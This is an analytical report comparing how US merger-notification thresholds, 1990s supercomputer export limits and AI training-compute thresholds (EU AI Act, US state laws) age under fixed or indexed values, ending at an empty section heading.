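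## Merger notification thresholds before and after indexing

US law requires companies to report mergers above a minimum deal size. That minimum stayed at $15 million from the late 1970s until 2001, when it rose to $50 million, and it has been indexed to national output since 2005.

Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies could complete a merger before the antitrust authorities knew about it, and undoing it was slow. The government needed 17 years of litigation to break up one merger involving the El Paso Natural Gas Company, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) history of the law. The act gave the FTC and the Justice Department advance notice, so that they could go to court before the companies combined. It did not change which mergers are illegal.

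### Which mergers companies must report

The buyer and the seller usually both file a form, then wait 30 days before they complete the deal. If officials want to look more closely, they send a "second request" for documents. The companies must then supply the documents and, in most cases, wait another 30 days. The agencies sent second requests for 41 deals in fiscal 2025, or 2.1 percent of those eligible, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

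Whether companies must report depends on the size of the deal and sometimes on the size of the companies. Leaving aside special exemptions, these are the rules for 2026, with amounts from the Federal Trade Commission's yearly notice:

| Value of the deal | Do the companies have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Up to $133.9 million | No |
| $133.9 million to $535.5 million | Only if one company has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million |
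| Above $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the size of the companies |

If the company being bought is not a manufacturer, the $26.8 million test counts only its assets. A large company that pays $500 million for a software start-up with $10 million in assets and modest sales does not have to report the deal, but it would have to at a price of $540 million. The economist Thomas Wollmann points out in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that the higher threshold can apply to companies whose value lies mostly in patents and other intellectual property, because these often do not appear on the balance sheet.

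### The fixed threshold before 2001

Representative Peter Rodino, one of the law's sponsors, told the House in August 1976 that the bill would reach only about the 150 largest mergers a year (Congressional Record, 1976). Companies reported 861 transactions in fiscal 1979, so the law covered far more than Rodino said it would almost from the start, before inflation had much time to lower the threshold's real value. Rodino was describing a version with a $20 million threshold, higher than the one Congress enacted, and a single merger can count as more than one transaction, but these differences seem too small to explain a nearly sixfold gap.

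The number of reported transactions then rose to 4,926 in fiscal 2000. To estimate how much of this rise came from drift, we need to know how many deals were just above the old threshold. According to Wollmann (2018), *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, companies reported an average of 1,732 deals a year worth less than $50 million and 1,240 worth more from 1994 to 2000. If all the smaller deals were above $15 million, the Pareto exponent is about 0.73. This is well below the 1.5 estimated for cash reports, so drift adds cases more slowly.

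Consumer prices rose about 2.4-fold between 1979 and 2000. With this exponent, inflation alone would have raised the count from 861 to about 1,600. National output in current dollars rose about 3.9-fold, and if deal values had grown at the same rate, the count would have reached about 2,300. The merger boom of the 1990s probably caused the rest of the increase. The number of reported transactions more than tripled from 1,529 in fiscal 1991 to fiscal 2000, while prices rose by only about a quarter. The total value of reported deals rose from less than $375 billion to about $3 trillion in seven years, according to the FTC's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2000*.

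### The reset of 2001

From February 1, 2001, Congress raised the threshold to $50 million. Consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1976, so the reset restored the original real value and added a little. It did not restore the threshold's size relative to the economy:

| | 1976 | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual threshold | $15 million | $50 million | $133.9 million |
| If it had followed consumer prices since 1976 | $15 million | About $46 million | About $85 million |
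| If it had followed national output since 1976 | $15 million | About $82 million | About $240 million |

According to the FTC, reported transactions fell to 2,376 in fiscal 2001, which included four months under the old threshold, and to 1,187 in fiscal 2002. The reset cannot explain all of the 76 percent fall, because the merger boom ended at about the same time.

Wollmann's averages help separate the two causes. About 58 percent of the deals reported before 2001 were worth less than $50 million. If that share had stayed the same, companies would have reported about 2,850 deals in 2002 under the old threshold. The slump in mergers would then have cut the number by about 42 percent from its level in 2000, and the reset would have cut the remainder by 58 percent. These estimates are approximate, partly because Wollmann leaves out some transactions, such as purchases of small stakes.

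The longer record also suggests that the reset itself had a large effect. Reports on deals above $50 million fell by 23 percent, from an average of 1,240 a year before 2001 to 950 a year in the decade after it. Reports on deals that the reset exempted fell from 1,732 a year to 5, although the number of such deals fell by only a quarter.

### Indexing to national output

The law sets the threshold each year by comparing gross national product with its level in the year that ended in September 2003, according to the U.S. Code. The first adjustment took effect in 2005. For 2026,

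$50 million × (latest GNP / 2003 GNP) = $50 million × 2.678 = $133.9 million.

Indexing the threshold from 2003 left out the growth of the previous three years. If Congress had indexed it from 2000, the threshold would be about $150 million.

The index can also lower the threshold. Wollmann's adjustment factors imply that it fell from about $65 million in 2009 to about $63 million in 2010, after the financial crisis. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that the thresholds tend to rise every year except in recessions.

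The other amounts in the reporting test rise by the same factor. The company-size tests, for example, have gone from $10 million and $100 million to $26.8 million and $267.8 million. If Congress had indexed only the deal size, the company-size tests would have excluded fewer and fewer of the deals above it. Filing fees and fines for failing to report follow consumer prices. The maximum fine was still $10,000 a day in 1996 but had reached $53,088 by 2025, close to its original real value.

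With indexing, the number of reported transactions has shown little long-term growth:

| Fiscal year | Deal-size threshold | Reported transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $15 million | 861 |
| 1991 | $15 million | 1,529 |
| 2000 | $15 million | 4,926 |
| 2002 | $50 million | 1,187 |
| 2016 | Indexed | 1,832 |
| 2020 | Indexed | 1,637 |
| 2021 | Indexed | 3,520 |
| 2023 | Indexed | 1,805 |
| 2025 | Indexed | 2,006 |

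Companies reported about 10 percent more transactions in fiscal 2025 than in 2016, while national output in current dollars grew by roughly 60 percent. In 2021, a merger boom that was over by 2023 gave the agencies twice as many deals to handle as the year before. A yearly threshold adjustment of a few percent could not have caused that increase. Indexing removes the long-term effect of growth but does not prevent such swings.

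If Congress had linked the $50 million threshold to consumer prices instead, it would be about $87 million in 2026. With the same exponent of 0.73, a price-indexed threshold would have produced about 2,700 reports in fiscal 2025, and a fixed $50 million threshold about 4,000.

Tying a deal-size threshold to national output makes sense because the price of a company depends on its expected profits, and total profits tend to grow with the economy over long periods. The threshold therefore keeps covering deals of about the same relative size. The match is imperfect, as the number of reported deals worth at least $1 billion rose from about 240 in fiscal 2016 to 618 in fiscal 2025, a larger increase than economic growth alone would suggest. The method also depends on deal values growing at a similar rate to output, and the computing used to train AI models does not grow at that rate.

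Rodino and President Ford both described the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act as covering large mergers, whereas indexing the thresholds to consumer prices would suit a law meant to catch every merger that could do a given amount of harm.

### The deals that indexing exempts

A threshold that rises every year can reduce coverage with little notice, just as a fixed one can expand it. After adjusting for inflation, the 2026 threshold is about 50 percent higher than the 2003 threshold, although nobody has voted for another increase. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes these yearly increases as part of the reason the vast majority of mergers do not undergo antitrust review.

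The estimates above suggest that indexing the threshold to output rather than prices exempted about 700 deals in fiscal 2025. Among the reported deals worth less than $200 million that year, 1.2 percent received a second request. At that rate, the 700 deals would have led to about eight more second requests, compared with the actual total of 41. That estimate leaves out harmful mergers that companies would not have attempted if they had to report them.

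Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, tried to measure this deterrent effect by comparing two groups of deals from before and after the 2001 reset, between 1994 and 2011. The newly exempt deals were large enough to require reporting before the reset but not after it, while the never-exempt deals were large enough throughout. Within each group, Wollmann compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, with all other mergers. A general slump should affect both groups. If companies had been avoiding mergers with competitors because officials would see them, such mergers should increase mainly among the newly exempt deals.

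Investigations of newly exempt deals fell from an average of 160 a year to 12, while investigations of never-exempt deals fell only from 286 to 250. Same-industry mergers also rose sharply among newly exempt deals compared with other mergers. When Wollmann repeated the analysis without deals above $150 million, and then without software companies, the relative increase was 21 to 25 percent, or about 240 extra same-industry mergers a year. Wollmann uses a higher figure of 324 a year to calculate how much of the economy was affected.

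The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that the reset affected more than $50 billion of output over ten years, or about a quarter of one percent of a single year's revenue in the industries studied. Its figure for all exempt deals is more than $400 billion, but about three-quarters of those deals were too small to report even before 2001.

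These figures may be too low, because they exclude the 60 percent of mergers whose price the companies did not disclose. In the later paper, Wollmann found that same-industry mergers increased relative to others among these deals too after 2001. Undisclosed prices also became more common, which suggests that some companies were trying to avoid attention.

### Whether the exempt mergers did harm

More mergers between companies in the same industry do not necessarily mean less competition. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the reset increased mergers but objects that the industry categories are much broader than the markets in which companies compete. Two funeral homes in different states, for example, belong to the same industry but are not rivals. Stapp also notes that the agencies blocked too few mergers to test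 whether the reset changed that number. They blocked an average of 13 a year before the reset and 9 after it.

The objection about categories weakens the evidence of harm more than the evidence of deterrence. Broad categories would include many harmless mergers, but they do not explain why same-industry mergers increased only among the newly exempt deals. Lower paperwork costs do not easily explain that increase either, since other newly exempt mergers saved the same costs. Stapp suggests that some companies may have been avoiding harmless mergers because they feared that officials would challenge them by mistake. If so, the reset helped those companies. Wollmann agrees that the results do not settle where the threshold should be, because exemptions also free officials to work on other cases.

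Later studies that measured harm more directly reached different results. Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023), in *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement*, examined 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016, using government records of which ones the hospitals had reported. Prices rose by about 5 percent on average after a merger, and they found no evidence that prices rose more after unreported mergers. They suggest that insurers may have told the agencies about harmful mergers that the hospitals hadn't reported. The study covers only completed mergers, so it cannot show how many mergers a reporting requirement would have deterred.

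Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* found that exempting kidney dialysis mergers from reporting did serious harm. About 4,000 US dialysis facilities changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only about half of these changes. Exemption reduced the chance of enforcement by about 90 percent. After exempt purchases that greatly increased local concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points, from 86 percent. Wollmann estimates that reporting every dialysis merger would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the agencies $10 million, not counting companies' reporting costs.

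The different results are plausible if officials hear about hospital mergers from insurers but rarely hear about dialysis clinic sales. The studies also measured different outcomes, since the government sets most dialysis prices and the harm from those sales showed up in patients' health.

The dialysis findings are a stronger argument against using deal size as a proxy than against indexing. A local market might contain only two clinics, worth $3 million to $5 million each. One could buy the other for less than even the 1976 threshold of $15 million, so slower indexing would not have brought the deal to the government's attention.

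Two other studies point to changes in the kinds of mergers companies make. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* reports that acquirers and their competitors earn higher stock returns in unreported mergers than in other mergers. The competitors' gains could reflect weaker competition or investors' expectations of further takeovers. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* links the 2001 reset to a shift towards larger deals, same-industry deals and repeat buyers, with different patterns in manufacturing and services.

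### What agencies can do about smaller deals

Antitrust law still applies to mergers that companies do not have to report. The FTC and the Justice Department can challenge one at any time, even after it closes, but they seldom do. In fiscal 2025, the FTC acted against eight deals and the Justice Department against ten. Only one deal in each group was unreported.

Several states, including California, Oregon, New York and Illinois, have created separate notice and review programs for health care mergers. Unlike a single national dollar threshold, these programs can take account of local markets.

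A shorter form for small deals, which Wollmann also recommends, would notify officials without requiring companies to file a full report. In February 2025, the FTC instead introduced a longer form, which increased the work required for each report without changing the threshold. A federal court in Texas struck down the new form a year later, and the agencies returned to the old one while the FTC appealed.

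## US export limits on fast computers from the 1990s to 2006

The US Commerce Department required a license to export computers above a certain speed to many countries. These export limits are the closest precedent for thresholds on the computing used to train AI models. Computers in the 1990s improved so quickly that a limit could become outdated within two years, and the government raised the limit almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002. The indexed merger thresholds, by comparison, rise by a few percent in a typical year.

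The US government wanted to keep fast computers out of foreign weapons programs. GAO's *Export Controls* of September 1998 lists the computers' defense uses as nuclear weapons, code-breaking, conventional weapons and military operations. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) wrote in their Congressional Research Service report, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, that a country that had already tested nuclear weapons could use simulations to improve its designs with few or no further tests, which would also hide its progress. A first bomb required much less computing, since American scientists had designed theirs with slide rules.

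### How officials measured speed

The limits used a unit called MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated a machine's rating from its specifications in three steps, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out:

1. Find the highest rate R at which each computing element, usually a processor's arithmetic unit, can carry out operations.
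2. Multiply R by 1/3 + W/96, where W is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplier is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers.
3. Add the elements together. If they share memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others counts at 75 percent. If they do not, the weights depend on how many there are and how fast the connections between them are.

Four elements that share memory and each perform 1,000 million 64-bit operations per second would therefore rate 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

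### Four tiers of countries

In January 1996 the Commerce Department began sorting countries into four tiers by the risk that they would misuse a computer or pass it on. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) gives the original limits:

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never |
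| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa, much of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, North Korea | For almost any computer, and officials usually refused |

Two of these numbers had stated reasons behind them. GAO reported that officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and that a Stanford University study had concluded that controlling slower machines would cost too much and become less and less effective. Officials also found that computers at or above 10,000 MTOPS had a significant number of strategic uses. The 7,000 figure would keep changing with the market, even though the computing needed for a given weapons problem would stay the same.

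### The limits from 1992 to 2002

The table shows the main license limit, which from 1995 is the one for civilian buyers in Tier 3. The limits come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. No continuous official series exists for ordinary hardware, so the last column combines individual figures from several sources.

| Announced | License limit, MTOPS | Ordinary hardware at about that time, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
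| 1992 | 195 | Intel 386, an older PC chip: about 6 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | No comparable figure |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Commercial machines expected within two years: up to 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Chips in almost every PC: roughly 1,200 to 1,900 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Apple Power Mac G4: about 2,775 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Server with eight Pentium chips: about 12,300 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Mass-produced Pentium multiprocessors: about 3,800 |
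| January 2002 | 190,000 | One Intel Itanium server chip: 6,500 |
| No change by 2004 | 190,000 | New desktop PCs: 6,000 to 12,000 |

The July 1999 changes were to raise the limit for military buyers in Tier 3 from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. The government dropped the distinction between military and civilian buyers in 2000 and merged Tier 2 into Tier 1 in January 2001.

Commerce had a separate limit for chips sold on their own. In July 1999 it raised that limit from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS because slower chips were in "almost every personal and business computer," according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised Microprocessor Rules* (1999). By then, an ordinary chip was almost as fast as the 2,000 MTOPS computers that the government had been treating as a military risk.

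### The 1998 defense authorization law

The 1996 rules let exporters decide whether a buyer in Tier 3 was civilian. In 1997, several American companies shipped fast computers without licenses to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to military users in China. Congress responded that November in the defense authorization law for fiscal 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

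The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only by sending Congress a report on the foreign availability of faster machines, their military uses and the effect on national security, and the new level took effect 180 days later. The law thus slowed changes to a number that was already almost two years old, since it matched the military limit of January 1996.

Under this notification rule, officials reviewed 938 proposed sales between February 1998 and March 1999 and let 828 go ahead without a license, a GAO official testified in the House Committee on Armed Services' *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (1999). They required license applications for 101 and eventually approved 16 of those. At the same hearing, Gary Milhollin, who directed an arms control group, said the process had stopped a sale to the company that ran India's plutonium-producing reactors. He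 predicted that raising the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS would send at least 100 American computers to military or weapons sites. The low threshold therefore caught sales that officials wanted to stop, but these were only about a tenth of the total.

The law also required officials to inspect in person every computer above the threshold that went to a Tier 3 country. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for machines that were no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

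In July 1999 the administration promised to review its limits every six months, according to the Arms Control Association. But each new notification level took effect only after a 180-day wait, so it was due for review about when it came into force. President Clinton's first increase took effect in early 2000, just as the White House announced the next one. Lou Gerstner, the head of IBM, called the second increase "only a short-term fix" in an industry statement, *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*, because faster chips were due within months. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

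### The Power Mac G4

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for consumers and designers, on August 31, 1999. The 450 MHz model performed at 2,775 MTOPS, according to an unofficial figure from TechJunkie. That was 39 percent above the notification line but less than half of the 6,500 MTOPS that Clinton had already proposed. Congress had until January 23, 2000 to review the change, so the old line applied to the G4 for almost five months.

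Apple had to wait until January to market the G4 in more than 50 countries, according to an Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000). Tier 3 contained 50 countries, so the notification rule probably accounts for most of them. Apple could sell a G4 to a civilian in China without a license if it notified the US government, waited up to ten days, and no agency objected. That process is manageable for a supercomputer but impractical for a product sold in shops.

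Apple used the restriction as publicity in a television advertisement that showed the G4 surrounded by tanks. The Commerce Department controlled the G4 under its rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, but Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* repeats Apple's inaccurate claim that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon.

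If the 60-day wait that Congress adopted a year later had already applied, the higher threshold would have taken effect in late September 1999, less than four weeks after the G4 launched. The administration had proposed a high enough threshold before the G4 went on sale, so most of the delay came from the waiting period.

### GAO's criticism of the increases

GAO repeatedly found that the administration had not justified raising the limits. A GAO official told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000) that officials had never defined "widely available," their main reason for the changes. Officials had also based the limits on the expected speed of future chips instead of actual sales. This kept the limits useful for longer, but it relied on forecasts from companies that wanted higher limits.

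The increase to 190,000 MTOPS shows the risk. The administration expected ten companies to sell servers with 32 Itanium chips by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, Unisys, was making them by May 2002, and some of the others had no plans to. Demand in the countries of concern was also small. In 2001, Commerce received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

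The security analysis was also thin. The administration argued in its report that fast computers would be of little value to countries without experience in using them, but it did not discuss China and Russia, which had such experience. GAO also pointed out that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the US Defense Department's computing needs. But computers below the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS may already have met most of those needs, so the figure is weaker evidence against raising the limit than it appears.

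The Commerce Department replied that it had consulted other agencies, industry and foreign governments. It also said that computing power was spreading even if the new servers had arrived late. The State Department accepted several of GAO's criticisms but said the government could no longer control fast computers effectively, mainly because buyers could link slower ones together.

### Clusters of small machines

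GAO concluded in *Export Controls* in December 2000 that licensing individual computers was ineffective because it could not stop countries from linking many uncontrolled ones into a cluster to work on one problem. Commerce quoted this conclusion back to GAO in 2002 to defend the higher limit.

GAO answered that clusters were slower for some work and harder to run, so a country that could buy a 190,000 MTOPS machine would avoid those drawbacks. An October 2001 Defense Department study also found that clusters did not match single machines. But the State Department noted that clusters could handle the vast majority of applications, and that American nuclear weapons laboratories were moving to them too. Both sides could be right, since a control that only delays a weapons program may still be worth having. The evidence suggests that the delay was shrinking, and a higher MTOPS limit could not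 restore it.

### The replacement metric of 2006

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. Under the new formula, exporters count only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, which matter most in scientific work. They multiply each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 otherwise. Then they add up the results.

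Suppose two computers each have 100 processors that each perform 10 billion such operations per second. The first has ordinary processors and rates 100 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3 WT. The second has vector processors and rates 100 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9 WT. With the new limit at 0.75 WT, only the second needs a license for export to a Tier 3 country.

The change fixed two errors in MTOPS. The old formula counted short operations used in multimedia, which overstated the scientific ability of cheap chips by up to a factor of two. It also rated groups of ordinary chips as equivalent to specialized supercomputers that were more useful for weapons research. The new formula was simpler, and officials expected it to reduce license applications by about 90 percent, which meant only six fewer applications in six months.

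The new metric did not solve the problem of clusters. Exporters do not add together the performance of computers connected by an ordinary local network, and officials chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters already offered comparable power. The threshold was also still fixed, so Commerce had to raise it again in 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and in 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. The 1998 law required the president to send Congress a report before each increase.

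### Resets when speeds double every 18 months

If computer speeds double every 18 months, a fixed limit loses a fifth of its value relative to computer speeds during a 180-day wait, and four-fifths in three and a half years. It would lose as much in a little over four years as the $10,000 cash threshold lost to inflation in 51 years.

Repeated resets kept the main limit from falling permanently behind computer speeds. It stayed at 7,000 MTOPS from early 1996 to mid-1999, then rose 27-fold in two and a half years. Speeds that double every 18 months would have grown about 16-fold over the full six years, so the later resets more than made up for the pause. The limit covered consumer machines for a while, then rose above the speeds of the machines companies were selling.

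The resets worked less well for the smaller limits elsewhere in the rules. One provision exempted computers below 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress of certain sales to countries that supported terrorism. Officials raised the main limit several times but overlooked this one, and by 2006 no controlled computer was slow enough to qualify. Another limit, for exports to such countries, was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386. The 2006 rule converted it to the new unit at roughly the same level. By then a new desktop computer was at least a thousand times faster, so the limit no longer separated powerful computers from ordinary ones.

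Even promptly raising the limit could not preserve the controls' original purpose. In 2001 the Energy Department concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. By 2004 some new desktop PCs had a theoretical rating above that, although their effective performance was probably lower. A 10,000 MTOPS limit would have required licenses for office computers, but raising the limit to keep up with the market let weapons designers buy the computing power that officials had wanted to deny them.

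## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

The export limits measured how fast a computer could work. Thresholds for AI models instead count the total arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and several American rules use 10^26.

The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. At that rate, a fixed threshold shrinks by four-fifths each year relative to the largest training runs. The computer export limits would have taken about three and a half years to shrink as much.

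### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it processes text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. This gives a simple estimate:

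training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of large models. That is almost four times the European threshold and less than half the American one.

Another method calculates the cost of reaching a threshold from the speed and price of the hardware. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used it in early 2024 (Clark, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*). An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 8 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs, which brought the cost to $104 million for 10^26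 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25.

Many developers keep the figures needed to calculate training compute secret, so Epoch estimates some models' compute from their scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method put Qwen-2.5 72B above the European threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

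Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, and auditors can check the amount afterwards. Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, lists these among the advantages of compute as a regulatory measure. A model's capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. Compute was also a reasonable proxy for capability when the EU drafted its law. At the time, pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced better models.

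### The legal triggers

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about the model and its safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
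| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; larger developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
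| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois audit rule comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may soon go further, as its governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

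The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities," which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities unless its developer can show otherwise, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The group the rules target therefore changes whenever the most advanced models improve, but the number used to identify it is fixed.

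At first, only the few models trained with the most compute exceeded the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found four such models at the end of December 2023, the month EU negotiators agreed on the Act.

No publicly known model crossed the American order's main threshold of 10^26 FLOP while the order was in force. The first model in Epoch's data above that level was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). President Trump had already revoked the order by then.

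California's law puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers," a group defined by both a compute test and a $500 million revenue test. The revenue test excludes small companies even if they train a very large model, so a compute threshold that comes to cover more models cannot by itself bring a start-up or a university under the full set of duties. But the revenue threshold is also fixed, and with 3 percent inflation it would lose about a quarter of its real value in ten years. The EU Act has no revenue test for its 10^25 FLOP presumption.

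### Kumar and Manning's forecast

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They used Epoch's database of notable models, which includes a model if it is highly cited, widely used, historically important, expensive to train or the best of its time at a recognized task. More than 450 of these models had compute estimates, and Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to the 296 from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because the database seemed to be missing many of that year's smaller models.

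The forecast has three steps:

1. Project the total computing used for AI. Kumar and Manning's main assumption was growth of 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of an earlier forecast of 3.4 (three-quarters of the weight) and the historical rate of 6.3 for training compute.
2. Set aside a share for training models that developers release. They assumed 40 percent in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
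3. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years.

The third step relies on a regularity in the data. If m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest training run, the share of training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is about

m^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1.

If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90 percent of the compute, and smaller models receive the other 10 percent. Models between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest size receive 9 percent. This is a tenth of what the largest models receive, but these models are also ten times smaller, so it is enough to train about the same number of them. Each tenfold band therefore contains about as many models as the next.

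How many models a band contains depends mainly on how much of the year's training compute the largest run uses. In an example in the paper, a largest run that takes half of the total leaves room for about 5 models per band, while one that takes 5 percent leaves room for 56. Past values varied a lot, so Kumar and Manning drew this share at random from between 5 and 50 percent, favoring lower values because they expected more companies to train models at the largest scale. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different draws. The table gives the median results, with 90 percent of the runs falling in the ranges in brackets:

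| Year | Models above 10^25 by year-end | Models above 10^26 by year-end | Models above 10^27 by year-end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

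The first three columns of results show the total number of models released up to each date, and the last shows one year's releases under a frontier-connected threshold, which rises with the largest training run so far. The median in the last column stays at 14 to 16 models a year because the threshold always covers models within a factor of ten of the largest run.

The equal bands also explain how coverage grows under a fixed threshold. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, it moves up about three-fifths of a tenfold band each year. With 15 models per band, each year should bring about nine more new models above the threshold than the year before. The medians are close to this, with 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48. The number of new models therefore rises every year, but by a shrinking percentage. Under the Pareto formula used earlier for incomes and cash payments,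 the same growth in compute would multiply coverage by a constant factor each year.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their 90 percent ranges. The test offers limited support because the data they used to fit the method included those years. Some of the ranges were also wide. For 2021, the median estimate was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with a range of 5 to 34, and the actual count was 19. The number of models covered by a frontier-connected threshold may therefore vary widely from year to year, even though the median estimate is steady.

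Other assumptions change the results considerably. If developers spend 70 to 90 percent of their compute on training, as a separate Epoch model assumed, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 rises from 165 to 221. If smaller models receive a much larger share of training compute than the database suggests, the median rises to 359. Giving the fast historical growth rate only a tenth of the weight lowers the median to 150. Epoch's latest data support giving that rate less weight, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, close to the growth in computing capacity assumed in the slower forecast.

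The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number that a law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that European rules don't apply to a model available only in China, and that developers might keep some models out of Europe to avoid the rules. Image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. These exclusions make the forecast too high as an estimate of regulated models. On the other hand, the database misses some models, especially those far below the largest, and companies that modify a covered model could become subject to the rules. Officials may also change the thresholds, which the forecast doesn't account for.

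### Models above the thresholds so far

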